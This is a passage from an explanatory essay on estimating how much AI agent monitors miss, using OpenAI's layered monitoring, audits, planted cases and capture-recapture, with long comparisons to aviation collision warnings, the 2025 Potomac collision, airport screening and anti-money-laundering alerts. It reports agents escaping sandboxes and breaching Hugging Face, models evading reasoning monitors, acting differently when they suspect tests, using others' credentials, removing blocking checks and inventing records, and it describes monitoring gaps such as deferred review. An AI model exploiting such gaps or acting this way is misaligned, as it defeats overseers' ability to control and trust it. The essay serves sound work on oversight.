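As long as R is greater than F, the model with the higher flag rate also has the higher base rate, so an operator can rank the models by base rate without knowing either error rate. The size of the improvement is less certain. If 20 of the severity 3 flags in each run were false alarms, the number of real cases fell from 53 to 14, a reduction of 74% rather than 53%.

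The weakest assumption is that the monitor's recall was the same for both models. Astra reveals less in its reasoning, so the monitor may miss more of its misbehaviour. If we ignore false alarms, recall would have to fall from, say, 90% for Sol to 42% for Astra to explain the whole difference. That would be a large drop for a monitor that also reads the agent's actions. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that many highly destructive actions are recognisable without the reasoning. Such a drop is more plausible for subtle misbehaviour, where an honest mistake and a deliberate one can look the same.

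The monitor's recall could fall again with each new model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this suspicion, severity 3 flags fell by about 57%. But a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI also gave a model a real and a simulated version of a session and had it judge which was real. It picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

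It isn't clear which way a model's suspicion that it is being tested would bias the result. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being tested. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for ranking them.

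Because the conversations came from earlier sessions, the simulation measures how Astra continues from situations that other models helped create, not how often Astra would get into those situations. Astra received fewer flags overall, but OpenAI reports that it received more for searching for credentials. A company that worries mainly about stolen credentials might have reason to prefer Sol.

An operator can make a similar comparison on live traffic by randomly assigning requests from the same users to two models over the same period and using the same version of the monitor for both. The monitor's recall would still have to be similar for the two models.

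Totals from different periods are much harder to compare. By late October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to more workloads and increased the number of misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11. It had also described a four-layer monitoring system, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The 1,000 conversations reported in March are therefore a poor baseline for later alerts, and an even worse one for Codenotary's 210,000 detections a day, which come from different agents doing different work and use a much broader definition of a detection.

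## Estimating what the monitor missed

To estimate how many dangerous actions the monitor missed, an operator has to examine some of the actions it allowed or find other evidence about them. The usual options are to audit a random sample, plant dangerous cases, compare the monitor with a second detector, or wait and see what goes wrong. Each relies on assumptions, and if they are wrong, the estimate can be far too low.

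### Random audits

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's four-layer monitoring system, which uses random sampling. The later layers use more computing power on fewer cases.

| Layer | What it does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | Monitored traffic, except frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex use |
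| 1: reviewing model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls | Everything the probes flag, a random 5% of the rest, and all the traffic that skips the probes |
| 2: investigating agent | Reads the agent's full history and can run code to check what happened | Cases flagged by the reviewing model |
| 3: automated investigation | Compares the transcript with network logs and other records | Cases from sensitive workloads |

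OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that meant false alarms. According to Diario TI, OpenAI adds the random 5% because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption for frontier training and Codex to the probes' sensitivity.

Reviewing a random 5% sample is a good way to discover a new kind of failure. If the probes miss 60 separate instances of it, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the sample provides little protection against a single event, which has a 95% chance of going unreviewed.

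The sample can reveal only the dangerous actions that the probes miss and the reviewing model catches. To learn what the reviewing model misses, OpenAI has to audit activity that the model passed. Its post lists audits of internal traffic as one way the company evaluates the system.

Suppose an operator audits a monitor that allowed 1,000,000 actions. Auditors examine a random 50,000 of them, or 5%, and find two dangerous ones. The best estimate of the number missed is

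2 / 0.05 = 40

The uncertainty is large because the estimate rests on only two findings. When events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of two gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected number. Dividing by 0.05 gives between 5 and 144 missed actions. If the monitor also caught 200 dangerous actions, its recall is probably between 58% and 98%.

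A larger audit narrows the interval slowly. To estimate the miss rate to within about 20%, the auditors would need to find roughly 100 dangerous actions. At 40 per million, they would have to audit 2.5 million allowed actions, or 5% of 50 million. If the misses tend to occur in the same sessions, the auditors would need to check even more actions.

Auditors can do better by sampling the riskiest actions more heavily. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions touch production systems or credentials, and 30 of the 40 misses are among them. If auditors check all 20,000, they will find those 30. They can spend the other 30,000 audits on a random sample of the remaining 980,000 actions, where they will probably find no misses. By the rule of three, this group would then contain at most about 98 misses, so the total would be between 30 and about 130. The operator would also have 30 misses to learn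 from instead of two.

The auditors also need a complete list of actions to sample from. METR and Redwood Research found that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. Diario TI reports that two settings under the client's control also switched off monitoring for new agents. A sample drawn from the monitor's log would miss all of this activity. Billing records or network logs would be better to sample from, because agents generate them whether or not a monitor is running.

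### Mistakes by the auditor

The 40 in the example assumes that the auditors recognise every dangerous action and never raise a false alarm. In practice, an auditor is another monitor with its own recall and false positive rate. If m is the share of allowed actions that are dangerous, an auditor with recall A and false positive rate G who checks n actions will on average report

n × [mA + (1 − m)G]

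This is the block-rate equation again, applied to allowed actions. The table shows how many misses two findings would imply for different auditors.

| Auditor | Estimated misses among 1,000,000 allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 40 |
| Catches half of the dangerous actions, no false alarms | 80 |
| Catches 30% of them, no false alarms | 133 |
| Raises one false alarm per 25,000 harmless actions | 0 |

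In the last row, the auditor would report two dangerous actions on average even if there were none. The operator can fix this fairly easily by having an expert check each finding. Low recall is much harder to fix, because the auditor's misses are hidden among the 49,998 actions it labeled harmless.

An auditor's recall on a general test set also probably overstates its recall on the dangerous actions that the monitor missed. An auditor that uses a similar model and reads the same transcript may miss them for the same reasons. It might catch 90% of dangerous actions in general but only 30% of those that got past the monitor. An auditor with more information than the monitor is more likely to notice dangerous actions that the monitor missed. For example, an engineer who can inspect the server after a command has run may see that the agent deleted a colleague's files even though the command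 looked routine.

### Planted and replayed cases

Operators can estimate how many dangerous actions a monitor missed, without searching for these rare actions, by planting some of their own and measuring the share it catches. Software engineers use a version of this method, called error seeding, in which they add known bugs to a program to estimate how many genuine bugs testers missed. Suppose an operator plants 100 dangerous commands among an agent's real actions, without letting them run, and the monitor catches 80. If it also caught 200 genuine dangerous actions, the estimated total is 200 / 0.8 = 250, so it missed an estimated 50.

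Estimating the monitor's misses from its recall on planted actions assumes that planted and genuine actions are equally hard to detect. Planted actions tend to be easier because the person who writes them has to know what the danger looks like. If the monitor caught 200 genuine actions and its recall on them is 50%, it missed another 200.

Replaying a real incident avoids invented details. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July's Hugging Face attack, its new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had "time to interrupt the activity", according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI reports that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay.

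One success would be weak evidence about recall even if OpenAI had not already used the incident to improve its monitors. A monitor that detects only 5% of such incidents would still have a one in 20 chance of passing. The incident was also unusually conspicuous. Agents coordinated through an improvised message board and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, which gave the monitors many opportunities to flag something. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of flagging each agent has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 300. A single agent quietly copying a password would give it far fewer chances. The speed of the alert is more encouraging, since the monitors needed only the first half-hour of activity after the escape.

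OpenAI seems to know about the September case, in which a model reached the internet, because its monitors caught it. The case can't simply be added as a second success, since a similar escape that the monitors missed, and that nothing else revealed, would not be counted as a failure. The July incident doesn't have this problem because OpenAI discovered it in another way.

A replay also can't show how people would have responded. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic wait for working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms. The July incident began in an evaluation, so under these rules an alert on a Friday night might wait until Monday, well past the 30-hour margin. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert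 within 30 minutes, which would solve much of the problem of delayed responses.

OpenAI's experience suggests that known cases can be a poor guide to unknown ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. A monitor's score on the new tests is better evidence of what it misses than its score on the old ones, but the next model may fail in another way.

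One partial solution is to search for new failures before they occur in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a model's tasks and environment, watch what it does and adapt their next attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would have detected these actions. This method covers a wider range of dangers than replaying old incidents. But because the auditors choose which situations to create, the results don't give the share of dangerous actions that the safeguards miss in ordinary work.

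### Two independent detectors

Biologists have a method for counting animals they can't see. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. With n₁ fish in the first batch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

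The same formula works for dangerous actions if two detectors each find some of them. Suppose a monitor flags 100 dangerous actions, a separate search of network logs finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 20 / 12 ≈ 167. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 actions found in the logs, so its estimated recall is 60%.

OpenAI claimed in March 2026 that its internal coding monitor had caught everything employees reported. If employees had reported 20 dangerous actions, all among 100 that the monitor had flagged, the formula would estimate a total of 100 dangerous actions and no misses.

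Even if the method's assumptions held, the estimate would be uncertain because there are so few reports. A monitor with 86% recall has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 reported actions, so up to 16 misses would be compatible with the result. With only five reports, up to about 82 misses would be compatible.

A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the two detectors find actions independently. It is hard to believe that an action employees notice is no more likely than any other to trigger the monitor. If an agent deletes someone's files, the owner is likely to complain and a monitor is likely to recognise the deletion, while both may miss an agent quietly reading a password it didn't need.

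The following invented case has 1,000 dangerous actions, of which 100 are conspicuous.

| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the monitor | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Found by both | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The monitor caught all 20 dangerous actions that employees reported, so the estimated total is 145 × 20 / 20 = 145. This equals the number the monitor caught, which implies that it missed none, but it missed 855. More reports of the same kind would narrow the interval around this incorrect estimate.

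Dependence can also bias the estimate upwards. If employees don't report an action once they know the monitor has flagged it, the overlap shrinks and the formula overestimates the total. The operator can avoid this by hiding the monitor's results from employees until they have reported.

A detector that uses different evidence is a better second check on the monitor than people who watch the same agent. The credentials alert that exposed the Hugging Face attack came from such a detector. In OpenAI's October system, however, the layer that compares transcripts with network logs comes after the reviewing model has flagged a case, so it can help confirm a catch but wouldn't reveal a case the model had passed. To estimate the model's recall, OpenAI would need to search the network logs separately and compare the cases found there with the ones the model flagged. The estimate would apply only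 to dangers that leave traces in the network.

### What later outcomes can show

Signs that an allowed action was dangerous may appear later, such as when a service fails or a colleague finds that a file is missing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to look for such signs at OpenAI. A reasoning model examines how users respond to an AI system to find and diagnose failures that nobody had thought to test for. This can reveal harm that the original monitor had no category for, but it depends on users noticing that something is wrong, and they won't object to invented replacement records if they don't know that an agent made them up.

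Outcomes are even less informative about the monitor's false alarms, because a blocked action has no outcome. If an operator counts an action as dangerous only when it causes damage, every correct block looks like a false alarm. Excluding blocked actions from the data removes both the correct blocks and the false alarms, leaving only the monitor's misses and the actions it rightly allowed.

Medical researchers face a similar problem, which they call verification bias. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis with an invasive procedure, such as a biopsy, and are much more likely to perform one after a positive test. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct for the bias.

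In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick. A test comes back positive for 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Doctors biopsy all 170 patients who test positive, but only a tenth of the 830 who test negative. They find two sick patients among those 83.

| | Using only patients with biopsies | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80 / 82 = 98% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 90 / 171 = 53% | 10% |

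The test looks much better at detecting disease than it is, and much worse at identifying healthy people. Doctors checked a tenth of the patients who tested negative, so the correction counts each of those they checked ten times. The two missed cases become 20, and recall returns to 80 out of 100.

The same bias occurs when a security team reads every blocked action but only a few of the allowed ones. The same weighting corrects it, but only if the team chose those few at random or for recorded reasons that the analysis can take into account. If the team investigates allowed actions mainly after something has broken, its sample will contain too many dangerous ones, and counting each several times will exaggerate the number of misses.

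Weighting can't recover outcomes that never happened. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem, with bail decisions as one example. Researchers can see whether a defendant fails to appear in court only if the judge releases them before trial. The judge may also have seen something in the courtroom that is missing from the data, so two defendants who look alike on paper may pose different risks. This makes it unreliable to infer what a jailed defendant would have done from similar defendants who went free.

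An automated monitor has an advantage here because the operator can save everything the monitor received before each decision. But finding comparable actions that the monitor allowed is difficult. If auto mode blocks nearly every force push that the user didn't request, the operator will have few allowed ones from which to estimate how harmful the blocked ones would have been.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, contraction, uses differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random and one judge releases nearly everyone. Researchers know what happened to most of that judge's defendants. They can rank the released defendants by an algorithm's predictions, remove those it considers riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and count how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear. They can then compare this count with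 the stricter judge's results without guessing what the jailed defendants would have done.

An operator could do something similar with two monitors. Suppose a lenient monitor reviews 100,000 actions and allows 99,800, of which 60 later cause damage. The operator then runs a stricter monitor on the records of the allowed actions and finds that it would have blocked 45 of the 60. If the stricter monitor would also have blocked the 200 actions that the lenient one blocked, it would have allowed 15 damaging actions. This calculation ignores undiscovered damage and anything an agent might have tried after being blocked.

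This method requires someone to run the lenient monitor and accept the damage. That may be reasonable in a copy of the company's systems, or for actions that are easy to undo. It would be hard to justify for an action that could expose customers' data.

### How much failure-free operation is enough

A company might prefer to wait, and point to its agents' long record without a disaster. The rule of three limits how much such a record can support. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines this problem for safety-critical software. The standard for the most critical systems on passenger aircraft was about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years.

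They considered an assessor who has no strong prior views about how often a system fails. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will work for another s hours is roughly

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has about an even chance of working for another 1,000. That is far too weak to support a claim about a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that realistic amounts of testing could not establish such low failure rates unless the assessor already had strong reasons to believe in them.

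To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a billion of a coding agent's actions causes a disaster, a company needs about three billion actions without a disaster. At a million actions a day, that would take more than eight years.

The agent and its work would also have to stay much the same throughout. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 within about three months. If a company replaces its model every 90 days, each model completes only 90 million actions, enough to support an upper limit of about one disaster in 30 million actions. The company could combine the records of several models only by assuming that the newer ones are at least as safe. It would also have to be sure that no disasters had occurred, which a monitor's log with no alerts can't establish.

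Later researchers have looked for ways to use other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a careful inspection of the code. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, start from the probability that a program has no faults that could make it fail. The assessor has to justify that probability but needs to know almost nothing about how often the program would fail if it had a fault.

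Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the program has no such fault, and the program then completes n tasks without failing. If it does have a fault, the failure rate is unknown. A high rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low rate would probably let the program survive the next n tasks too, so the worst case is a rate in between. Even then, the program has at least a 97% chance of completing another n tasks. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, the chance is at least 83%. Both figures are much higher than Littlewood and Strigini's one half, entirely because of the prior evidence.

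This can work well for a small, fixed rule, such as one that blocks an agent from connecting to the internet, because engineers can inspect the rule and try to prove that it has no exceptions. It is much harder to justify for a monitor based on a language model. For example, Anthropic's own tests of auto mode's classifier found misses, so nobody could reasonably be 90% sure that it has no faults.

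Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a version for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It replaces the probability that the system has no faults with a degree of confidence that its failure rate is below some small value. That is a more realistic starting point for an AI agent, but a company would still need evidence to justify the confidence. Audits and tests could provide it, but the company would need to show that their results apply to the model it is using now.

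## Aviation: collision warnings, flight data and security screening

Jet airliners collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, or roughly once every nine years at current traffic levels. Collisions are too rare to judge a collision-warning system by, so aviation has had to find other ways to measure how often danger arises and how well its safeguards work.

### Collision warnings in safe traffic

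Large US airliners must carry TCAS II, a traffic alert and collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report on an accident near Washington, explains how it works. TCAS queries nearby aircraft's transponders, radio devices that reply with data such as altitude. It then projects the flight paths to estimate how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass.

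If another aircraft might become a threat, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, Traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for it. If a collision looks possible, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the systems coordinate their instructions. A resolution advisory is closer to a flag than to a block, because the pilots still have to carry it out.

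Most resolution advisories concern aircraft that are already safely apart. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) covers 36,689 advisories from the airspace around five US cities and regions in 2008 and 2009. Under US rules, an aircraft flying on instruments may pass 500 feet above or below one flying visually. But TCAS has a vertical alerting threshold of at least 600 feet, so two aircraft correctly spaced 500 feet apart trigger an advisory whenever they are due to pass close enough horizontally. About 66% of the advisories came from encounters with this spacing.

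Another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet above or below other traffic. TCAS has no information about the pilots' intention to level off, so its projection continues the climb or descent.

The International Civil Aviation Organization calls an advisory unnecessary if TCAS followed its specification but there was no risk of collision. By that definition, about three-quarters of these advisories were probably unnecessary. Radar doesn't record what pilots intended, so Olszta and Olson inferred this from the distances between the aircraft. A few of the advisories may have involved real errors that happened to end with the aircraft at a normal distance.

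However, the designers of TCAS wanted some of these advisories. About 40% to 45% of all resolution advisories require pilots only to keep their current vertical speed. The designers set the thresholds so that level aircraft 500 feet apart would receive this advisory, because a sudden climb or descent at that distance would leave little time to react. Following it takes almost no effort, and it may prevent a mistake.

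From February 2020 to February 2025, the US average was 21.7 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, or about one per 460 flights. This rate depends heavily on the surrounding traffic. An airport with many light aircraft flying visually nearby tends to have more advisories than one without, even if nobody makes a mistake.

### The risk ratio

To measure how much protection TCAS provides, researchers simulate the same encounters with and without it and compare the results:

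risk ratio = risk of a near-collision with the system / risk of a near-collision without it

A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it removes 90% of the risk. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which has worked on TCAS for decades, defines a near-collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It estimates that an actual collision is about a tenth as likely as a near-collision.

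Suppose researchers simulate 100,000 encounters, of which 1,000 end in a near-collision without TCAS. With TCAS, 80 of those 1,000 still do. Another 20 encounters that would otherwise have been safe end in a near-collision because an advisory led a pilot to manoeuvre into danger. The risk ratio is (80 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.1.

The 20 extra cases have real counterparts. According to *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009), version 7.1 was designed to correct two potential safety problems, one of which was pilots responding the "wrong way" to an advisory to adjust their vertical speed.

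The risk ratio corresponds to the false negative rate, 1 − R, in the missed-danger rate, but it also covers how pilots respond and any danger the system creates. Multiplying it by the frequency of encounters that would otherwise end in a near-collision gives the remaining risk. Researchers can estimate that frequency from radar data and the risk ratio from simulation, so they can tell whether dangerous encounters have become more frequent or the warnings have become less effective.

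No one can draw that distinction from the advisory rate, as the planned successor to TCAS shows. The NTSB cites safety studies by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in which the new system, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. If resolution advisories fell by the same share, the national rate would drop from 21.7 to about 7.6 per 10,000 flights. Someone who counted each advisory as a collision averted would conclude that ACAS Xa gave about a third of the protection, while someone who used advisories to measure danger would conclude that flying had become almost three times as safe. No airline was using ACAS Xa when the NTSB adopted its report in January 2026.

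A risk ratio also depends on assumptions about how pilots respond. In its simulations for the NTSB, Lincoln Laboratory assumed that pilots would follow every resolution advisory, starting five seconds after the first one. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes official guidance that responding late, or being reluctant to depart from a controller's clearance, could greatly reduce or cancel the protection.

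For example, say the risk ratio is 0.1 when pilots respond correctly and 1 when they ignore the advisory. If they respond correctly in 60% of dangerous encounters, the overall ratio is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46. That is more than four times the risk with perfect responses, but the number of advisories could be the same.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter route along the river that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33.

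Two warning systems worked as intended. About 26 seconds before the collision, the control tower's radar display raised a conflict alert. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. They said they could, and he approved their request for "visual separation", which made them responsible for avoiding the jet. About 19 seconds before the collision, TCAS gave the jet's pilots a traffic advisory, but PSA Airlines had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

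There was no resolution advisory because TCAS II suppresses them when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 280 feet. The system's designers had introduced such limits to prevent false alarms, which aircraft waiting on the ground were setting off in arriving planes. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limits, so pilots still could not get a resolution advisory, the stronger warning, during the last part of every landing.

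Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each configuration, varying the errors in the position data. It assumed that pilots would not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory, so under the existing limits the jet's TCAS did not reduce the risk of a near-collision (a risk ratio of 1). Allowing resolution advisories down to 300 feet reduced that risk by more than 65% with TCAS II and by more than 90% with ACAS Xa. These results apply to one encounter and don't show how many extra false alarms a lower limit would cause at other airports. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa.

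The airport's advisory rate did not indicate the danger. In the five years up to the month after the accident, TCAS issued 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with the national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. Differences in traffic may explain some of the gap, but the rate could not have revealed conflicts in the final part of the approach, because TCAS issued no resolution advisories there.

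Past success may also have made the people involved less alert. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as head of the NTSB, Homendy (2026) said that frequent use of visual separation leads controllers to expect it to work. This can make it harder for them to notice when it fails, especially when they are busy. She cited a study in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. In this case, the controller had 26 seconds after the conflict alert.

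### What ordinary flight data showed

Airlines also look for danger that didn't trigger a warning. In flight data monitoring, an airline analyses recordings from ordinary flights and counts exceedances, cases where a measurement such as speed or altitude passes a set limit. PSA Airlines tracks its safety data as rates per 10,000 flights so it can compare periods with different amounts of flying.

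Airlines can also compare themselves with others through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that pools data from 45 airlines and many other organisations. A contractor removes identifying details before analysing the data. Separate programmes collect voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, and managers can't use an accepted report to discipline the person who made it. Without that protection, people might stop reporting their mistakes, and the fall in reports would look like an improvement in safety.

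The Army had no flight data monitoring programme for its helicopters, but radar data that the FAA analysed after the accident show what such a programme might have found. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 17% of recorded helicopter positions were above the altitude limit, but 260 of 523 flights, about half, exceeded it at least once. Some readings slightly above the limit may be measurement errors, since the altimeter in the type of helicopter involved sends altitude to the transponder in steps of 100 feet and the limit there was only 200 feet.

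Exceedances are recorded whether or not a warning sounded, so they can reveal dangerous conditions even where TCAS suppresses its advisories. But a flight can break a limit without coming close to an accident. For example, a helicopter flying 100 feet too high is much less dangerous when no jet is on the approach.

The distances between aircraft provide some of that missing information. ASIAS analysts examined 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 and counted how often an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other.

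| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1.6% |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 0.02% |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 0.009% |

The final report prints the last share as 0.004%, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.

Many of the 15,214 events may have been routine cases of visual separation rather than near-accidents, but the radar data can't identify which. The 85 closer events are more worrying. All 85 happened while the airliner was arriving, and dividing them by arrivals alone would roughly double their rate. Even that rate could understate the danger on runway 33, which took only about 7% of landings when traffic was arriving from the south.

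Of the 210 events in which the aircraft were less than 600 feet apart horizontally, at least 125 had a vertical gap of 200 feet or more, because any with a smaller gap would be among the 85. In most of these passes, the vertical gap was therefore the larger part of the safety margin. Yet half of the helicopters on the nearby stretch of Route 4 had flown above their altitude limit. Even a helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33.

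### Who had the data

Several organisations held records that could have pointed to the problem, but none combined the evidence. The figures below come from the NTSB and cover different periods.

| Record | What it contained | Who could use it before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-based risk system (ARIA) | 390 airliner-helicopter encounters a month within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | FAA and ASIAS |
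| Radar-based flight paths (PDARS) | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet | FAA |
| Airline flight recorders | 111 traffic advisories and 1.6 resolution advisories a month caused by helicopters | Each airline for its own flights, and ASIAS |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | About 18 close calls a year | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | None near the airport | Army |

The number of traffic advisories is itself too low, because about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport didn't record them.

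The Army's empty record meant very little. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that Army safety personnel did not recognise the routine altitude excursions and close encounters because they had no flight data monitoring and took little part in reporting systems. An Army official told investigators that Defense Department policy required such monitoring but that nobody had funded it.

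PSA Airlines had its own flight data and pilot reports but no access to the FAA's radar-based distances. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had triggered advisories in other aircraft. One operator changed its procedures after learning of its involvement. Telling operators promptly matters because the evidence is hard to reconstruct later. When Lincoln Laboratory tried to identify the other aircraft in 366 resolution advisories near the airport, it was confident in only 123 cases.

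The FAA had the most data, but it hadn't used its flight-path records to track close encounters or aircraft exceeding altitude limits. Its ARIA system did flag 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken the rules, which can easily lead reviewers to pass an encounter that was legal but dangerous.

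There was also no agreed definition of "too close". Price, who led the NTSB's work on the safety data, reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. Without a standard measure, the FAA couldn't easily tell whether 85 events at this airport were unusual. The NTSB recommended an objective definition and a public database of encounters.

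Better statistics might not have been enough, because some controllers at the airport had already recognised the problem. After a near-collision in 2013, controllers there formed a working group on helicopter traffic. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* says that the group recommended moving or removing Route 4 and that the FAA did not do so. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it said the term referred to ground movements.

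After the collision, the FAA closed the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The closure reduces the number of dangerous encounters, and would do so even if every warning system failed. It should also reduce the number of traffic advisories that helicopters cause there, even though TCAS has not changed.

### Airport checkpoints

Airport security is a simpler example of the difference between how often danger occurs and how well a safeguard detects it. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) publishes the number of firearms its officers find per million passengers. A rise in this rate could mean that more passengers are carrying guns or that officers are finding a larger share of the guns being carried.

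Covert tests address the second possibility by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. According to press reports in 2015, undercover testers got 67 of 70 items past TSA screening. If those reports are right, officers found 4.3% of the items, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 12%.

Suppose officers find eight guns per million passengers. The number they miss depends entirely on their recall.

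| Share of guns found | Guns carried per million passengers | Guns missed per million passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 4.3% | 187 | 179 |

The last row is not a good estimate of how many guns get through, because testers try to hide their items and may know how the checkpoint works. Officers probably find a much larger share of the guns that travellers have forgotten are in their bags, because nobody has tried to conceal them. We can therefore infer very little from the interception figure about the chance of stopping a determined attacker, or from the covert tests about how many travellers forget their guns.

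The TSA could estimate the number of forgotten guns by planting guns in ordinary bags, without hiding them, and measuring the share that officers find. It could also record how many harmless bags officers search. If officers found the same share in the same test each year, a rise in interceptions would be good evidence that more passengers were carrying guns.

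## Financial surveillance: alerts, suspicious activity reports and refused transactions

A bank analyst who reports a customer for possible money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money) may never learn whether the customer did anything wrong, whereas an airport officer who finds a gun in a bag knows at once that the search was justified. Banks and governments publish very large counts of alerts and reports but know much less about how many were correct.

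### From a payment to a report

Suppose a café owner in the United States deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row. US banks must generally file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash. Some people split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid that report, a crime known as structuring. The bank's monitoring software has a rule for this pattern, so it raises an alert. Banks also use statistical models to detect activity that is unusual for the customer.

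An analyst then examines the account. If the café has always taken about $9,500 on a busy day, the analyst will probably close the alert. If its takings have suddenly tripled, the bank may file a suspicious activity report (SAR). According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, banks must generally file one when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. The bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps it in a database for investigators.

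By then the cash is already in the account. The alert and the report are both flags, and neither stops a payment.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* gives counts for several of these steps. In 2018 the institute surveyed 19 of its member banks about their work in the previous year.

| Step | Count in 2017 | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | Not given | Transactions monitored |
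| SARs filed | Over 640,000 | 4% | Alerts reviewed |
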